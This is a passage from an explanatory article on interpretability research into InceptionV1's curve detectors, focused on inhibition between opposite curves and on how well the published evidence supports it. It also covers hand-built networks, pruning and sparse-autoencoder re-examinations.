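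Some negative weights may do nothing useful. In an informal, preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them. The compression created "interference weights" between unrelated features. When they trained a second network from a different random start, only the useful weights came out similar in both networks.

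In another of their networks, the features came in two sets of 100, and features from different sets never appeared together. Some of the weights between the two sets were very large and negative. A negative weight between two such features does little harm, because it can only suppress a feature that is already absent. A small arch and a small bowl can't occupy the same place either, so large negative weights between their curve detectors could, in principle, be harmless artifacts.

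This doubt applies to the curve grids because they pass through the bottleneck in 3b. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) found interference weights in a trained language model by multiplying its weights through a similar narrow stage, which expanded its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" favoured "utions" as the next fragment. That sequence never occurs in the training data, and the weight made predictions slightly worse. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and removing the 70 percent with the least effect barely hurt the model. A large weight in a curve grid therefore does not prove that the network uses it.

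The same model also contains negative weights that affect when a feature fires. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code. Other kinds of blank space excite it about as much through the model's attention mechanism, but strong negative weights from those characters keep it from firing. Inhibition in the curve circuit would similarly keep a neuron from firing in response to a near match that also excites it.

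The inhibition in the curve circuit is more likely to serve a function than to be a by-product, because there are echoes for it to remove and the negative weights follow the path of the preferred curve. The regularity of these weights across orientations is weaker evidence, because an arch and a bowl exclude each other at every orientation and a by-product could be just as regular. Olah, Turner and Conerly also found that interference weights became more structured with longer training.

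Early layers should also have less superposition than later ones, because features can share neurons safely only if they rarely appear together, and most photographs are full of edges and curves. But the missing curve orientations suggest that 3b has some superposition.

### Dogs, colours and backgrounds

InceptionV1 uses inhibition in a similar way for dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two run through three layers and inhibit each other at each step, which Olah and colleagues describe as "sharpening the contrast". A head has fur, eyes and a snout whichever way it faces, so it probably excites both pathways to some extent, much as a bowl faintly excites an arch detector. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Because the pathways inhibit each other, these neurons respond more readily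 to either direction alone than to both at once, somewhat like an "exclusive or".

Later colour neurons, by contrast, are inhibited most by similar hues. Olah and colleagues explain that the network has already separated very different colours by then, so inhibition can concentrate on similar ones. This sharpens the response in the second sense, by narrowing the main peak. If the explanation carries over to curves, inhibition between opposite curves should matter less after 3b, where the echoes have gone. This is worth testing, though the change from shapes to objects in 4a would complicate the comparison.

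Negative weights can also carry information about what surrounds an object. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, removed inputs of each sign from networks trained on ImageNet. Removing positive inputs disrupted the structure of objects, while removing negative ones mainly altered background textures. This difference disappeared in networks without rectified activations, which fits the view that the ReLU gives excitation and inhibition different roles. In monkeys, clearing the background around a neuron's preferred feature increased the neuron's response.

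Background inhibition is probably different from inhibition by opposite curves, which comes from negative weights along the preferred curve itself. Curve detectors also seem to have weak background inhibition, since parallel lines beside the curve slightly inhibit them. This would help them distinguish a single strong curve from a repeating texture.

The OpenAI group suggests that a related shortcut might explain why the curve neurons are, oddly, excited by short perpendicular lines. If parallel lines silence a perpendicular-line detector that normally excites the curve neuron, the curve neuron loses only that excitation, so the inhibition has a limit. Direct inhibition from an opposite curve has no such limit, because the late arch detector's pre-activation keeps falling as an early bowl detector fires more strongly.

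## How well the analysis has been checked

To verify the curve circuit by hand, OpenAI researchers looked at weight diagrams, sorted photographs by eye and wrote a replacement network from scratch. The evidence is strong that the ten neurons detect curves, but weaker about inhibition, because most of the checks recorded when the neurons fire, and an output of zero doesn't show whether a neuron was inhibited.

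*Curve Detectors* makes four separate claims: curves themselves cause the neurons to fire (causality), many kinds of curve do so (generality), the neurons have no important second function (purity), and together they cover all orientations (family). Inhibition is not one of these claims, though it is relevant to purity because a neuron that also fired for the opposite curve would be less pure. However, a neuron could be pure without any negative weights.

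### The seven arguments

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments in *Zoom In* that these neurons detect curves. Most of them say little about inhibition.

| Argument | What it shows about curve detection | What it shows about the inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to excite a neuron reliably contain curves | Nothing direct, since the method looks for excitation |
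| Dataset examples | The photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves at its preferred orientation | The most negative responses come from badly misaligned curves, as inhibition would predict |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite a neuron only near its preferred orientation | Late detectors have no echo, but the cause remains open |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph turns, one detector stops firing and the next starts | Nothing direct |
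| Implementation | The weights form a readable method for detecting curves | The negative weights are visible |
| Use | Later neurons for circles, spirals and 3D curvature take input from the curve detectors | Nothing, since these weights come after 3b |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by a person produce similar responses | Depends on whether the design includes the inhibition |

Feature visualization gives causal evidence because everything in the optimized image is there to make the neuron fire more, whereas a photograph of a clock contains a curve along with much else. Optimizing with an added term that rewarded variety still produced curves.

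Only the argument from implementation is based on the inhibitory weights themselves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, though they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Confirming an interpretation of the weights also requires testing a prediction about how the neurons behave.

The way later neurons use the ten neurons provides a check on whether they detect curves. If they do, later neurons that depend on curve information should take input from them, and this is the case. An equivalent check for inhibition would be a later neuron that works only because the curve detectors stay silent for opposite curves. The group did not describe such a neuron.

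Olah and colleagues concede that a rare second stimulus could still exist, and compare their evidence to what neuroscientists expect. They credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves, which later became some of their best evidence.

### The hand-built network

In the 2020 talk, Olah asked how the group could know it wasn't fooling itself. One answer was a "clean room reimplementation", a software term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without looking at the original network's weights, and Cammarata expanded the result for *Curve Circuits*.

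The design begins with Gabor filters, small striped filters that respond to edges in one direction. These feed rough line detectors called "proto-lines", which feed line detectors and early curve detectors. The lines and early curves then combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, a neuron gets positive weights from simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape.

A short program can apply this rule using the geometry of a circular arc. At the point at angle *φ* from the circle's centre, the tangent is at *φ* + 90 degrees. At the top of an arch, *φ* is 90 degrees and the tangent is horizontal, so a horizontal line detector should get a positive weight there. At 45 degrees, on the right flank, a detector for lines that slope down to the right should get the positive weight. Each family of detectors consists of rotated copies, so rotating one template of weights gives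 the others.

The artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do over a range of radii and orientations. This is the best evidence that the group understood curve detection, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a network that didn't work. However, the artificial detectors do not handle colour and texture as the natural ones do, so the rebuilt algorithm explains the geometry of curve detection better than it explains how the natural detectors work on photographs.

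The available descriptions don't establish whether the hand-set weights include inhibition from opposite curves. The known design rule concerns positive weights along the tangent. Similar responses to drawn curves don't settle the question, since a negative bias can also remove an echo when every drawing has the same contrast. Even if the design does include the inhibition, its success would show only that the inhibition works in that network. Showing that the inhibition is needed would require a second version without it.

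Two numbers often quoted about this work describe size and simplification, not accuracy. The first, about 50,000 parameters, appears as the size of both the hand-built network and the natural circuit. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, uses it for the natural circuit. Both uses could be right if the two have the same layout, but the figure doesn't mean that a person chose 50,000 numbers one by one. The second number, a fiftyfold simplification, is an estimate of how much rotational symmetry reduces what a person has to understand. Ten rotated copies alone would reduce the work by a factor of ten at most, so the estimate must also count something else.

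Nanda also reports that the group inserted the hand-coded neurons into the model and mostly recovered its original performance. That would be a much harder test than testing them on drawn curves, but Nanda gives no figures and warns that image models are outside his expertise. The same list also implies that there are eight curve detectors. It's best to treat the reported recovery as a lead to follow up.

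### Editing the weights

Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard in *Zoom In*, that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In an example from Olah's talk, removing a detector for dog heads and necks facing right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is a good test of that detector, but it removes the neuron's entire output and concerns a different circuit.

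The group mentions "circuit editing" among the techniques that came out of its project on the curve family, and suggests that it could stop the neurons from responding to short perpendicular lines. *Curve Detectors* gives no results for circuit editing, including this use of it.

The best independent check of the inhibition comes from Hamblin and colleagues' work on tense images. They split the input to neuron 379 of 3b into positive and negative contributions for each image in ImageNet's validation set. The images with the largest negative contributions contained curves at opposing orientations, which agrees with the OpenAI group's findings. Some other images contained an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, and the heatmaps showed the two separately.

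Each contribution is an earlier neuron's activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that activation would change the later neuron. When Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on the outputs of several networks, the contributions added up to nearly the right total, except when traced back to very early layers or pixels. So the negative contributions are probably real. But because the method measures an intact network, it can't show how the neuron would respond to other curves if the negative contributions were removed.

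No published experiment appears to have removed only the inhibitory weights between opposite curves and measured the effect. The general studies of inhibition described earlier removed negative connections but reported no results specific to this circuit. The bottleneck in 3b makes the experiment slightly awkward because changing any one stored weight would also affect other connections.

A researcher could compute a late arch detector's response twice, once normally and once with the early bowl detector's input to that neuron set to zero. If the inhibition removes the echo, a weak response to bowls should return. If the bias or the shape of the excitatory weights is enough to remove it, the output for bowls should stay at zero. Zeroing the inputs from the detectors a quarter turn away should instead widen the main peak. The experiment is worth doing because these predictions, which follow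 from the account in the previous section, could easily turn out wrong.

### Small weights and automatic pruning

The group mostly inspected the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* says they don't know how much the many small weights matter, but they suspect these could be important because some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Small weights matter if they add up. If 200 minor inputs each contribute 0.05 to a neuron's pre-activation and all have the same sign, they total 10, which could outweigh a few strong inputs. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.7 in size. A diagram of the strongest inputs doesn't show which is the case.

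The authors suggest two partial solutions to the problem of small weights. Researchers could study networks trained to have few of them, though the findings may not carry over to ordinary networks. They could also compress many weights into a few components, but a component can mix unrelated features and be harder to interpret than a neuron. The hand-built network offers some reassurance, since its simple rules reproduced the responses to drawn curves. It had trouble with colour and texture, which may be where the small weights matter.

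Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies the choice of connections in a hand-made diagram and how much of a neuron's behaviour those connections preserve. Their method chooses connections automatically. It scores every grid of weights by its estimated effect on a chosen neuron, keeps the highest-scoring grids and deletes the rest, with no retraining. They tested it on 60 neurons in each of several networks, including Inception, by comparing the responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning.

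Scores based on gradients preserved the responses better than scores based on weight size. This is a fair criticism of the OpenAI group's diagrams, which rank inputs by weight size, because a large weight from a neuron that rarely fires may have less effect than a modest weight from one that fires often. The criticism applies less to the curve grids than to most of the diagrams, since the evidence from the grids includes an orderly pattern as well as large values.

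In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the program reduced one neuron's circuit from 12,864 grids to 13 while keeping its responses highly correlated with the originals. The neuron's feature visualization, a picture of what excites it, suggested that it detected something complicated, but the small circuit mainly detected a magenta dot. Such pictures can therefore mislead, and the curve diagrams use them as labels.

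Another AlexNet neuron, a detector of concentric circles, responded positively to arcs but negatively to right-angled corners. The program extracted small circuits that preserved this inhibition. This is the pruning result closest to opposite-orientation inhibition in curve detectors, but it concerns corners rather than opposite curves, and the experiment kept the inhibitory connections instead of removing them.

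Much of the original evidence relies on visual judgement. Olah and colleagues respond that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that claims about small circuits are easy to falsify. This defence works well for the existence of curve detectors, which anyone can see in the tuning curves, but less well for the rule about excitation and inhibition, because a script could count from the weights how many pairs follow it.

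### Forced rotations and other models

The network with 16 forced rotations, described earlier, tested a prediction made in advance. In it, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and counterparts of InceptionV1's boundary detectors, its detectors for fur parting in a particular direction, and its "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves sticking out.

The design guaranteed rotated copies of some features, and the prediction correctly identified these particular features as being among them. The evidence would have been stronger if the researchers had listed the features they expected beforehand and counted how many didn't appear. The forced symmetry would make the weights between opposite curves match across orientations, but it wouldn't determine whether those weights were positive or negative.

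*Zoom In* shows curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1. It also reports some of the same low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. It calls this evidence "anecdotal" and says a proper test would require characterizing the features in several models and then showing that the same weights connect them in each. The planned third curve article, which is missing from Distill's list, would have been the natural place for that test.

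*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in vision transformers, which differ greatly from InceptionV1 in design because they divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. The researchers drew curves with different angles and curvatures, and plotted each detector's highest activation at every angle. The results support the idea that curve detection is universal across vision models. They can't show whether inhibition is universal too, because plotting only the highest activation at each angle discards the weaker and negative responses.

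### Newer tools, same neurons

Gorton's 2024 study with sparse autoencoders supports the original account of curve detection but raises doubts about treating neurons as its basic units. The autoencoder filled gaps in the family of curve detectors. It also split neuron 359 of 3b, a double curve detector, into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. When Gorton trained more autoencoders with stronger pressure toward sparse activity, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which suggests that the leftover feature was partly an artifact.

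A neuron with two preferred orientations has no single opposite orientation. An early curve might inhibit one of the neuron's features and excite the other, and a grid for the whole neuron would mix the two effects. Gorton's features could separate these effects, but the study doesn't trace the weights behind those features. In a further experiment, even the features most concentrated in the 5x5 branch had only about 80 percent of their positively weighted neurons there, so grids for that branch may miss part of a curve feature's input.

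Gorton also found an error in the Lucent library's popular copy of InceptionV1. Conversion from another programming framework had slightly changed local response normalisation, which scales down activity when nearby channels are also active, and this significantly altered the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected the error before the study, but a researcher who tested inhibition on the faulty copy would be testing a different network.

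*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), by Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, is the most recent re-examination. It used a method that can assign a feature several dimensions instead of one. In InceptionV1, one 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the individual neurons and Gorton's features each capture part of one continuous "curve manifold".

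The block's response was broken down into waves around the circle of orientations. A wave that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59 percent of the variance, one that repeats twice for 18 percent, and one that repeats three times for 12 percent. The first changes sign between an arch and a bowl, but the second has the same value for both, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Opposite-orientation inhibition would change this balance. Let *B*(*θ*) be an early detector's response, and subtract *k* times the response of its opposite:

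*B*(*θ*) − *k* · *B*(*θ* − 180°)

A half turn reverses waves that repeat an odd number of times and leaves those that repeat an even number of times unchanged. The subtraction therefore multiplies the odd waves by 1 + *k* and the even ones by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5, so the subtraction triples the parts that distinguish an arch from a bowl relative to the parts that don't.

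The large first wave fits this account, but a smooth response with one peak can have a large first wave without any inhibition. Fel and colleagues studied activity, not the weights that produce it. They also link the second wave to curve families that they say Olah and colleagues found to repeat after 180 degrees. But the families that Olah and colleagues describe as repeating at that angle respond to lines, edges and changes in texture, not curves.

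### Hand analysis today

Very few researchers worked on image circuits, according to *200 COP in MI*, and most of the field has turned to language models. Nanda thinks language models are far more likely to be central to the most consequential future AI, but expects at least some lessons from image networks to carry over. The curve circuit was unusually well suited to analysis by hand because it has a few families of neurons with strong symmetry.

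Some of the unfinished work is manageable. Nanda suggests adding colour to the hand-coded detectors and measuring how much of the original performance they recover. He also suggests causal scrubbing, which replaces activity inside a network with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if an explanation is right, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Nanda expects that adapting this method to images would take considerable thought, because precisely controlled images are hard to make.
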